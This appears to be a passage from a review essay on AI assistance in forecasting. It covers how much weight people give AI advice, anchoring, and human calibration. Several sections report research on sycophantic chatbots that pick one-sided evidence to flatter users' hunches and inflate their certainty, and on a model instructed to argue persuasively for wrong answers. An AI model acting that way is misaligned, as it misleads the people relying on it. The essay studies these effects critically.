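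The radiology result is fragile, though. In several of Martin's alternative analyses, including one that measures calibration separately at different levels of confidence, the link with calibration can't be distinguished from noise. Yu and colleagues, who had earlier studied 140 of these radiologists, found that performance without AI didn't consistently predict who would benefit. Martin also worked on the photograph experiment, so the two studies are not fully independent.

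Neither study shows that improving people's calibration would make AI more useful to them, because calibrated people may differ in other ways. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) comes closer, with an experiment on AI-assisted decisions. The researchers calibrated some participants' self-confidence, and those participants became more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time, while participants without this help did not. Calibration is therefore a more promising trait for an organisation to work on than curiosity or humility, since training can improve it, sometimes in less than an hour according to studies that Caplin and colleagues cite.

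Forecasters may find it harder to use what they know about their own ability than the participants judging photographs did. Those participants knew roughly how good the AI was and saw only a number from it. Someone asking a chatbot about an election gets a persuasive argument and often has little idea how reliable the model is on elections. Forecasters also wait months to learn whether they were right, which makes it harder to discover how good they are.

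### Superforecasters and other experts

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned superforecasters to make some forecasts with a language model and others without one. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) reports that AI assistance improved "human superforecasting accuracy" by 23%, but it is describing the trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which "superforecasting" was the name of an assistant, not a description of the participants.

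Good Judgment uses AI for tasks from writing questions to writing reports and keeps people involved in all its client work, but it hasn't published a comparison of its superforecasters with and without AI. Superforecasters could plausibly benefit because they might catch the AI's errors. De Neufville notes that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, are overconfident in their reasoning or miss connections that other forecasters would make. But he adds that human forecasters make the same errors, and experts often give algorithmic advice too little weight.

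For experts in a particular subject, the closest evidence comes from a study in which 97 researchers bet in April 2023 on whether published findings would replicate, as summarised in a review on PREReview, a website for reviews of scientific preprints. In all of the six fields except marketing and education, markets where researchers traded alongside AI agents did as well as markets of AI agents alone, or better. In sociology, the mixed market had the lowest average error, but at 0.424 it was only a little better than the 0.5 from always answering 50%. The agents received $500 and the people $25 per market, so the agents may have had more influence on prices. The researchers traded alongside the AI instead of consulting it, so the study can't show whether an assistant would have improved their own judgment.

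In the observational studies of financial analysts, AI seems to help newcomers to a company most but to make forecasts less accurate when workloads are heavy. None of these studies shows which effect would be larger for a newcomer with a heavy workload.

Some people now contribute to forecasts by building AI forecasters instead of using assistants, and that may require different skills. In *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people who had won prizes for their bots in recent tournaments. Five had no forecasting experience, and two of those five had finished in the top ten. This shows that people can succeed without experience, but not that experience is useless, since everyone interviewed was a winner.

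A trial that measured who benefits would need more people than one that measured only the average benefit. If researchers split a sample into two equal halves, the margin of error for the difference in benefit between them is about twice that for the overall benefit, so equal precision requires about four times as many people. That is a particular problem with superforecasters because there are so few. It would probably be better to have each superforecaster answer many questions, with AI help on a random half, much as Caplin and colleagues did with photographs. The other half would show how well each person forecasts alone, information missing from the Polymarket pilot.

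## Whether forecasters give AI advice the right weight

Forecasters must be taking good advice if AI assistants make them more accurate, but they are probably taking bad advice too if assistants mainly add confidence. People who would leave forecasting to the AI worry instead that users will dilute a good forecast with a worse one of their own. All of this can happen because the same weight on advice can be too low with one AI and too high with another. The evidence suggests that people adjust poorly to the quality of an AI's advice unless they soon learn whether it was right, and even then imperfectly.

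### How far a forecaster should move

Moving towards advice isn't an error in itself. Suppose a person and an AI both forecast a quantity, and neither is systematically too high or too low. Let h be the variance of the person's errors (their average squared size) and a the variance of the AI's. Let c be the covariance of the two, which is positive if they tend to miss in the same direction. If the person puts a weight w on the AI's forecast and 1 − w on their own, the average squared error of the result is

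(1 − w)²h + w²a + 2w(1 − w)c

This is smallest when

w = (h − c) / (h + a − 2c)

For example, if a person's typical error is 10 units, h is 100. A strong AI might have a typical error of 5 (a = 25) and a weak one 20 (a = 400). If the person's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each AI's, c is 10 for the strong AI and 40 for the weak one.

| | Strong AI | Weak AI |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the AI | 90/105 = 0.86 | 60/420 = 0.14 |
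| Typical error of the person alone | 10 | 10 |
| Typical error of the AI alone | 5 | 20 |
| Typical error with a weight of 0.5 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Typical error with the best weight | 4.8 | 9.6 |

Someone who moves halfway toward the AI's forecast relies too little on the strong AI and too much on the weak one. With the strong AI, the person's error falls from 10 to 6.0, but copying the AI would have cut it to 5. With the weak AI, the person would have done better without advice.

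If a forecaster and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight on the AI's forecast is 0.5, which means the forecaster should move halfway toward it. This holds however correlated their errors are, unless the errors are identical. A less accurate forecaster should move further.

The covariance matters more when one forecast is clearly more accurate. If the correlation in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the best weights would be 1 for the strong AI and 0 for the weak one, because the less accurate forecast would add nothing. Someone who wrongly treated the errors as independent would choose 0.8 and 0.2. This mistake is easy to make with a language model, which may draw on the same news as the person asking. Radiologists seem to make it with AI tools. In a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists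 gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information and didn't allow for the overlap between the two.

The best weight also changes from question to question. Suppose the AI's error variance is always 30 and its errors are unrelated to the person's. The person's error variance is 90 on ordinary questions but only 10 on questions where they have inside information. The best weight on the AI is then 0.75 on ordinary questions and 0.25 on the others. Balakrishnan and colleagues' *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people in practice use a constant weight, whether or not they have valuable information the algorithm lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarises their results as showing that people rely too much on algorithms when their own insights are more valuable, and too little when they are less valuable. In the example above,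 a constant weight of 0.5 would produce both mistakes, even though it is the average of the two best weights.

### Weights in a forecasting game

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured how much weight people gave different advisers. As part of a university course, 69 participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. In each round they forecast before and after seeing a recommendation, which supposedly came from the city's own "enterprise" AI, an outside "personal" AI or a human expert. The researchers had set all the numbers in advance, so the game measures how people respond to a labelled number, not to a conversation with a chatbot.

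| Adviser | Fitted weight | 95% interval | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

The two measures weight the same forecasts differently. The average weight of advice excludes rounds where the gap between the first forecast and the advice was below five units, and counts the rest equally. The fitted weight is the single number that best predicts everyone's final forecasts, and it counts each round in proportion to the square of the gap. If someone moves 2 units toward advice that is 10 away and 70 units toward advice that is 100 away, the average weight of advice is (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45, but the fitted weight is (10 × 2 + 100 × 70)/(10² + 100²) = 0.70. The higher fitted weights therefore suggest that participants moved a larger share of the way to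 the advice when it was far from their first forecast.

The average weight of advice describes a typical revision, while the fitted weight depends more on large revisions, which matter most for accuracy. But the two measures rank the advisers in opposite orders, and none of the differences in the average is statistically significant. The advisers also appeared on different questions in a fixed order. The game therefore can't show whether people trust an AI more than a human expert.

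Liu and Sinchaisri's study suggests that participants may have given AI advice too little weight. In one later set of rounds, participants saw recommendations from both AIs, and their final forecasts had an average error of 30.3. Ignoring their own first forecasts and averaging the two recommendations would have reduced that error to 25.0. In other rounds with two AIs, Liu and Sinchaisri estimated that participants gave their first forecasts a weight of 0.35. The evidence is limited because the error comparison uses just one round per person, drawn from four scenarios.

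People can also give an AI no weight by not consulting it. In ten rounds, participants had to type a short code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation. Twenty of the 69 never saw it, though some of them may have tried and failed. Researchers can't detect this kind of underreliance in a trial that shows everyone the advice.

People's stated trust in advice can also differ from how they act on it. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated language models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but made similar donations whether they had talked to a model, a person or nobody.

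### Aversion and appreciation

Before chatbots, psychologists had found evidence that people trust algorithms too little, but also evidence that people prefer algorithms to other people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments on why people trust algorithms too little. In one, 361 people used MBA students' application data to forecast how well the students had done. Some first watched a statistical model forecast the results of 15 students and saw how far off it was. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

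In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it was clearly better than human forecasters. Human forecasters' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about MBA students, and 90% to 97% larger when ranking American states by air passengers. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% had seen the model do better. Seeing the model's mistakes consistently reduced confidence in it, but seeing people's larger mistakes usually didn't reduce confidence in people.

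In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people relied more on advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than on identical advice labelled as coming from other people. When participants guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph, they gave the advice a weight of 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human label. The corresponding weights were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predictions of romantic attraction. The 119 researchers who predicted the results of the attraction experiment expected, on average, that people would prefer human advice.

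The two sets of results are compatible. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and people in the 2015 experiments who hadn't seen the model make mistakes were also generally willing to use it. The teams also asked different questions. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly made people choose between the model's forecasts and their own, and people are attached to their own judgment. When Logg and colleagues offered a similar choice, 88% preferred an algorithm to another participant, but only 66% preferred it to themselves.

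People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, with 671 people, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 earlier participants. Participants gave it a weight of 0.34. If those 314 people were about as accurate as the participants and the algorithm averaged their estimates, the best weight was 314/315, or nearly 1. An error that everybody shared wouldn't change this, because a participant's own estimate would contain it too. People gave advice from one other person a weight of 0.24, which was closer to the best weight for that advice, about 0.5.

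Experts may underweight algorithmic advice even more than the public does. Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals heavily discounted all of it, and were less accurate than the public when it came from an algorithm. The evidence that they discounted the advice is stronger than the evidence that this made them less accurate, because the accuracy comparison covers only three forecasts, and slightly different outcomes could have made their scepticism look justified. One piece of advice, a 20% chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, looked good because Tesla fell 3,770 cars short. Another gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyberattack, and the sanctions happened.

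### Anchoring or reasonable updating

People may also move towards an AI's forecast because of anchoring, the pull of a number beyond what its information justifies. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) recounts Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, in which people watched a wheel that looked random but was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%.

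If each estimate was a weighted average of a person's own view and the number on the wheel, the weight on the wheel's number was (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 0.36. That is close to the average weights of 0.38 to 0.44 in Liu and Sinchaisri's game, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differ and the people who saw the wheel gave no first estimate. Still, it shows that a moderate weight on AI advice doesn't prove that people are using the information in it.

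An experiment could separate anchoring from trust in AI by showing three groups of people different numbers after their first forecasts. The first group would see numbers they knew were random, so the right weight would be zero and any pull would be anchoring. The second group would also see random numbers but believe they came from an AI, and any extra weight they gave them would reflect trust in the AI. The third group would see the AI's real forecasts. If people judge the content of advice as well as its source, the third group should give it more weight than the second.

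Giving people deliberately wrong advice is a weaker test on its own. Collins discusses a 2022 study in which Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples that matched that figure. In the main task, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58%. They treated workers' tendency to follow the wrong predictions as anchoring. Collins objects that people who have good reason to think an AI is 85% accurate should usually follow it. He is right, because advice can be worth following even if it turns out to be wrong.

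*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiments with a language model. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student, it was right on all, half or none of the first four questions, and students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, which the students had been unsure about, it always disagreed with them.

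After four right answers, the model changed students' minds 95% of the time. After four wrong answers, it still changed their minds 61% of the time, compared with the roughly 40% expected from their uncertainty alone. This is hard to defend as a reasonable response to the model's record, because when there are only two options, an adviser that has been wrong four times out of four is a reason to pick the other answer. But the students had also heard an argument, and in a later experiment conversations were considerably more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. The arguments didn't help them on the fifth question, where 51% were right before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

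Jones and colleagues also found signs of algorithm appreciation. In their last experiment, participants followed advice from language models 83% of the time and from human advisers 65% of the time.

These were reasoning questions, and the model had instructions to be as persuasive as possible. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that its effect was much larger than in comparable studies, which tend to find shifts of about 10 percentage points. One of those studies used forecasting questions. The trial by Schoenegger and colleagues did give forecasters a deliberately bad assistant, but without their estimates from before they used it, nobody can tell whether they anchored on its advice. No experiment seems to have compared a language model's advice on real forecasts with numbers that people knew were random.

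### Remedies and what they cost

Feedback has the largest measured effect. When participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments saw the right answers as they went along, they followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which model to trust.

Forecasters often wait months for this kind of feedback. They could practise on questions that resolve within days, but an AI's record on those may be a poor guide to its record on longer ones. Feedback can also put forecasters off a good AI. In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, seeing the outcome after every practice forecast led people to abandon a model that was more accurate than they were. Showing forecasters average errors over many questions might help more than showing each mistake as it happens.

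The evidence that making people deliberate helps is weaker. Rastogi and colleagues found that workers with 25 seconds per question were more likely to reject the reversed predictions than workers with less time, but Collins notes that the result was barely significant. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the time in several ways, and one group also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. The arrangements that made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, so overall accuracy hardly changed. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time on anchoring in four studies with 898 people.

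Showing people an AI's uncertainty should in principle work better than slowing them down, because it helps them judge when to rely on the advice. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, the group that saw the AI's confidence gained little, but "low" and "high" are crude labels, and better signals may help. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites work by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, who found that warnings and endorsements helped people adjust AI forecasts for unusual cases. However, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliable measures of uncertainty are harder to compute for language models than for older predictive models.

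Another common suggestion is to write down one's own forecast before looking at the AI's. All the students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment recorded an answer first, and the always-wrong model still persuaded most of them. The experiment had no group that skipped this step, so it doesn't show that the remedy fails. No trial seems to have tested the step separately for forecasts made with a language model. Writing down a forecast first would probably reduce overreliance on weak AI, but it could make people stick to their first estimates when the AI is strong.

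The best-known remedy for underreliance is to let people edit the algorithm's forecasts. In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its output, even slightly. Collins reanalysed the data from one of their experiments and found that people's changes made no difference to accuracy on average when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, but made the forecasts worse when they could change ten of them. Tight limits on editing therefore seem better, since they get people to use the model without letting them make its forecasts much worse.

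*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they have, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. The paper proves, in simplified models, that this gives more accurate predictions when human judgments contain random error. For example, a sales manager who knows that a big customer is about to leave can say "subtract 200 orders" without estimating seasonal demand, which the algorithm does better. But the manager has to know what the algorithm has already taken into account, which is hard to tell with a chatbot that searches the web.

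Some remedies withhold or alter the advice. Withholding the AI's forecast prevents people from copying it, but the Polymarket pilot suggests that people who would have copied it then lose most of the benefit. Liu and Sinchaisri tried moving the enterprise AI's recommendation to the opposite side of the truth from the personal AI's, so that the errors would cancel if people weighted the two recommendations equally. Average error was 5.5 units lower than with ordinary advice, but the 95% interval ran from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher. The researchers calculated the shift from the true outcome, which a real adviser wouldn't know. Users would also soon stop trusting an adviser they caught distorting its recommendations.

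An organisation could avoid some of these problems by recording its staff's first forecasts and the AI's forecasts for the same questions, estimating h, a and c from the results, and combining the forecasts itself. It would need a long record, preferably for each type of question. It would also have to update the AI's weight whenever it changed models, since a weight based on last year's AI would probably be too low for this year's.

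## Whether confidence still tracks accuracy after AI help

People who grow more confident with an AI's help become more overconfident only if their confidence rises more than their accuracy. In the most direct experiment on this, the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed almost exactly the same size, although people using AI underestimated their remaining mistakes by a larger factor. There is stronger evidence that people's confidence is distorted when a chatbot picks evidence to suit them, or when seeing an AI's stated certainty shifts their own certainty toward it.

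### Law school problems with ChatGPT

In the first study in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people worked on 20 logical reasoning problems from the entrance exam for American law schools and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They solved 12.98 on average but thought they had solved 16.50. In an earlier study by other researchers, 3,543 people without AI solved an average of 9.45 of the same problems, so ChatGPT seems to have added about 3.5 correct answers. The participants guessed that they would have solved 11.61 without ChatGPT, so they thought it had added about 4.9.

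These people might have overestimated themselves without AI too. The second study therefore included its own group without AI, and all participants could earn a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Own estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Mistakes made | 6.69 | 10.29 |
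| Mistakes implied by own estimate | 2.87 | 6.38 |

ChatGPT raised actual scores by 3.60 and estimated scores by 3.51, so people overestimated themselves by about as much with it as without it. The published test statistics imply a 95% interval for the change in the overestimate from about 0.9 points smaller to 0.7 points larger. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) nevertheless presents this research as showing that the overestimate grows. The first study fits that reading, but its comparison group came from a different study. The second study had its own control group, which makes its comparison fairer but not perfect, because Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only five of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

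The result looks worse for ChatGPT's users if we count mistakes, because they made 2.3 times as many as their estimates implied, compared with 1.6 times for people without AI. ChatGPT's users made fewer mistakes overall, so an overestimate of nearly four points was a larger share of their total. Someone deciding how carefully to check finished work would probably care more about this ratio than about the gap in points.

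Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person are compared, the right one had the higher rating about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it. Chance would give 50%, so people were only somewhat better than chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and AI help didn't make them worse at it.

Much of the overestimation seems to come from overrating ChatGPT. Afterwards, participants in the first study thought it would have solved 17.7 problems by itself, but it solved 13.65. A few people seem to have entered impossible numbers above 20, which inflates the 17.7 average a little. Moore and Healy's theory implies that people will underestimate themselves if an assistant lifts their scores above what they expected. That didn't happen here because people expected too much from the start, predicting a score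 of 15.96 before seeing any problems.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence. That claim is too strong, because a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The questionnaire also asked people to judge their own knowledge, and someone who overrates their grasp of AI may overrate their reasoning as well.

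Another large experiment, reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), also found no clear evidence that AI help makes people worse at judging their own performance. Its 704 participants predicted their scores out of six on a final test. On average, they underestimated their scores, by 0.93 points in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with AI and no further intervention. The differences among the study's five groups weren't statistically significant.

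### Advice on planning an event

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) tested whether merely receiving advice changes people's confidence. They asked 300 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. For the second and third events, 146 randomly chosen participants saw a plan from ChatGPT, which they could use or ignore. Before and after planning each event, everyone rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7.

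According to the paper's abstract, exposure to advice increased both confidence in the AI and self-confidence. The increase in confidence in the AI is clear, at 0.24 standard deviations (p < 0.001), but the evidence on self-confidence is much weaker. Advice made no detectable difference for someone who started with average self-confidence (p = 0.999). It did weaken the relationship between people's self-confidence before and after the task, with a slope of 0.79 without advice and 0.68 with it (p = 0.042). People who started one standard deviation below average therefore ended about 0.11 standard deviations higher with advice than without, and people who started one standard deviation above average ended about 0.11 lower. Advice seems to have slightly reduced the differences in self-confidence between people rather than raised it overall.

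By one measure, the plans were better with advice, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer compared with 43.5% without it. However, GPT-4 both wrote the advice and scored the plans, so people could score well by copying the advice. Colombatto and colleagues also secretly removed three important steps from each piece of advice. People who received the advice included 17.9% of these steps in their plans, compared with 24.7% for people planning alone.

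So the plans became more complete without a general rise in self-confidence, the opposite of what we would expect if assistants mainly added confidence. But people also came to trust the AI more while its advice was leading them to overlook things. Everyone planned the first and fourth events alone, and self-confidence fell slightly between the two, by about the same amount whether or not people had received advice in between. Advice had no detectable lasting effect on confidence in the AI either.

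### Chatbots that agree with the user

An ordinary ChatGPT answer to a reasoning problem doesn't depend much on what the user already believes. But forecasters often start with a hunch, and chatbots tend to be sycophantic, giving answers that fit the user's views at the expense of the truth.

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and asks a chatbot about her strengths. It lists five facts, each twice as likely to turn up if she were going to win as if she were going to lose. If the forecaster treats them as a fair sample of independent evidence, he doubles the odds of 1.5 to 1 five times and reaches 48 to 1, or 98%. But if the chatbot would have found five such facts for either candidate, they are not evidence, and his expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.38.

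Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that even people who reason perfectly will each become surer of their guess if they don't know that a chatbot is choosing examples to fit it. On average, they get no closer to the truth.

In a test of the idea, 557 people tried to solve a classic puzzle by working out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot then showed them more sequences over three rounds. Someone who suspects that the numbers must go up by two will see 8, 10, 12 as confirmation, even though that sequence fits both rules.

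Among people who saw even numbers from a random list, 29.5% found the rule, compared with only 5.9% of those who used the normal version of GPT-5.1 and 8.4% of those who used a version instructed to confirm their guesses. The normal version also raised confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic versions did. The confidence results are less reliable than the discovery results because 16.1% of people in the random group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

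Flattery may matter less than the choice of evidence. When the chatbot was told to make people feel clever but not which sequences to show, 11.8% of them found the rule, no worse than with the normal version. Rathje and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports a similar pattern. In three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. The one-sided facts caused the change in certainty, while the validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average in intelligence and other traits, which Moore and Healy call overplacement.

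*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports another three experiments, in which a single conversation with an AI about a personal conflict left people more convinced that they were in the right. Political views and personal conflicts have no established correct answers to check against, so neither set of experiments can show how much of the extra certainty was unwarranted.

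An experiment excerpted by Human Progress also offers evidence against the worry. In it, 1,500 people made choices in 30 situations drawn from economics and the social sciences. The AI measurably favoured their initial leanings and flattered them, but its advice still moved them away from those leanings on average, contrary to what most surveyed experts had predicted. This may be because even a biased list of considerations includes some that the user had not thought of. The result suggests that a sycophantic tone doesn't reliably make people more extreme, but the experiment measured people's choices rather than how certain they were.

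### Catching the AI's confidence

An AI's stated confidence can also affect how confident people are. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, occupation and education. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 in which they saw an AI's prediction after giving their own, and then 40 more alone. In the middle stage, the AI was right 80% of the time and its average stated confidence was 80.4%.

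People's confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's confidence. The average gap between the two fell by 0.42 standard deviations when the AI was present, and was still 0.30 standard deviations below its starting level after the AI was removed. Their own accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout.

For most people, moving towards the AI's confidence was a move in the wrong direction, because 201 of the 270 were overconfident in the middle stage but less confident than the AI. If someone who is right 64% of the time goes from 72% confidence to 75%, their overconfidence grows from 8 points to 11. Moving towards 80% would help someone who started at 90%, but only 25 people were more confident than the AI. Before people saw the AI, those who were more accurate were also slightly more confident (r = 0.17), but this link almost disappeared afterwards.

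When an AI's confidence makes people surer of their own judgment, they may ignore its advice because they see less reason to change their minds. Among participants who could revise their predictions, those with worse calibration more often kept a wrong answer when the AI had the right one, and their final decisions were slightly less accurate.

However, everyone in the experiment saw the same AI, and no group made all 120 predictions alone, so practice could explain some of the change. Li and colleagues point out that confidence fell among confident people and rose among unconfident people, but unusually high and low averages tend to become less extreme when measured again anyway.

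Chatbots often don't give a percentage, but the length of an answer may have a similar effect. Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in a language model's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### A deliberately cautious AI

If people pick up an AI's confidence, an AI that sounds less sure than it should might make overconfident people better calibrated. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tests this. It also fills the gap in Li and colleagues' design, because different participants saw different levels of confidence. 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in photographs were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and learned the answer after each one. They then judged another 100, but saw an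 AI's verdict after each one instead of the answer. Finally, they took a test with no AI and no answers.

The AI was right about 94% of the time. One group of people saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. A second group saw probabilities corrected to match its accuracy, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the cautious version improved people's calibration. That group's calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups' hardly changed. The cautious group's full Brier score, which includes calibration error, improved from about 0.255, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, to about 0.223.

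The explanation is that the cautious AI's less extreme probabilities were a better example for people who were often wrong. At the start, participants were right only about 70% of the time, but almost half of their answers were 10% or lower or 90% or higher. A well-calibrated AI with 94% accuracy also has to give probabilities near 0% or 100% most of the time, so seeing them gave participants no reason to make their own less extreme. Participants who saw the cautious version gave less extreme answers in general, but they don't seem to have learned which cells were difficult.

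Understating an AI's confidence can mislead people. A doctor who sees 75% when the model's record justifies 95% may overrule a correct diagnosis. The paper rejects secretly misreporting an AI's uncertainty. It proposes keeping the accurate probability available and openly labelling any altered version as a teaching aid. It also cites earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI exaggerated its confidence, because they trusted it more. A cautious display could therefore be good for training but bad for the decisions people make while using it. Nobody seems to have tested whether people still learn from such a display when they know it understates the AI's confidence.

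Forecasters may not need a distorted signal. The conflict between honesty and teaching arose because the AI could nearly always identify the type of cell. No AI can know the result of a close election in advance, so a well-calibrated forecast might be 55% or 60%. By reporting such forecasts honestly, an AI would often set an example of caution.

### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

A miscalibrated AI would matter less if people learned to adjust for it. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving dots for a second, saw which colour an AI said was more common and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. After each of the 50 trials, they found out whether their judgment was correct.

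The AI was right half the time in every version, but its confidence followed one of four patterns. In the reversed pattern, it was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgments in first 10 trials | Correct judgments in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

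People corrected for an overconfident or underconfident AI remarkably well. The reversed pattern was much harder, and 44% of the people who saw it never really learned it, compared with under 15% for each of the others. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance a person gives it of being right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

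Here b is general trust in the AI and w is how strongly the person responds to its confidence. After each answer, people adjust both numbers in proportion to how wrong they were. On average, they started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they assumed an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. In the reversed version, successful learners ended with w at −2.15, so they took higher confidence as a sign that the AI was more likely to be wrong. The others ended with w near zero, so they had learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not to use it in reverse.

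This learning could also undo the benefit of a deliberately cautious AI. The people judging blood cells didn't see the right answers while they were seeing the AI's probabilities. If they had, they might have noticed that the AI was right more often than its probabilities implied, and stopped lowering their own confidence in response.

### Forecasts that resolve months later

The good results in *Learning to Trust* depended on 50 immediate answers and an unusually clear signal. An ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from its confidence alone. Forecasters have a much harder task. If an AI gives an 80% chance to events that happen 70% of the time, it would take about 80 such forecasts to resolve before the difference reached 1.96 standard errors. A forecaster could ask all 80 questions at once, but if each takes three months to resolve, the first answer would come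 too late to adjust the second forecast. A new model may also have replaced the AI by the time the answers arrive.

Forecasters also have to learn how to combine the AI's confidence with their own. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, analyse this mathematically for yes-or-no decisions. With ten levels of human confidence and ten of AI confidence, there are 100 combinations, and in the worst case a person has to learn what to do in each one separately. The task is easier if the event always becomes more likely as either the human's or the AI's confidence in it rises. The person then has to learn only ten cut-offs for the AI's confidence, one for each level of their own. But the analysis assumes that the person learns the outcome after every decision.

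The drift towards an AI's confidence is more likely to carry over to forecasting, because it doesn't depend on learning the answers quickly. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it was stronger among people who weren't told whether they were right. Those who were told no longer differed significantly from their starting point once they stopped working with the AI. Forecasters waiting for an election result are more like the first group. Sycophancy could also do more harm in forecasting than in the number puzzle, because forecasters can't test a hunch by asking for another sequence, as people doing the puzzle could.

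These experiments are only indirect evidence because none of them used real forecasts. The Nvidia experiment did, but its only sign of confidence was whether people wrote decimals. Better evidence may already exist in the records of forecasting tournaments. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p should expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), so someone who answers 90% every time expects 0.09. If those events happen 70% of the time, the actual score will be about 0.25. Researchers who have probability forecasts from people with and without AI could calculate the difference between expected and actual scores for each group and see whether AI widens it, without asking anyone how confident they felt.

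## Whether a human and an AI together beat the better of the two

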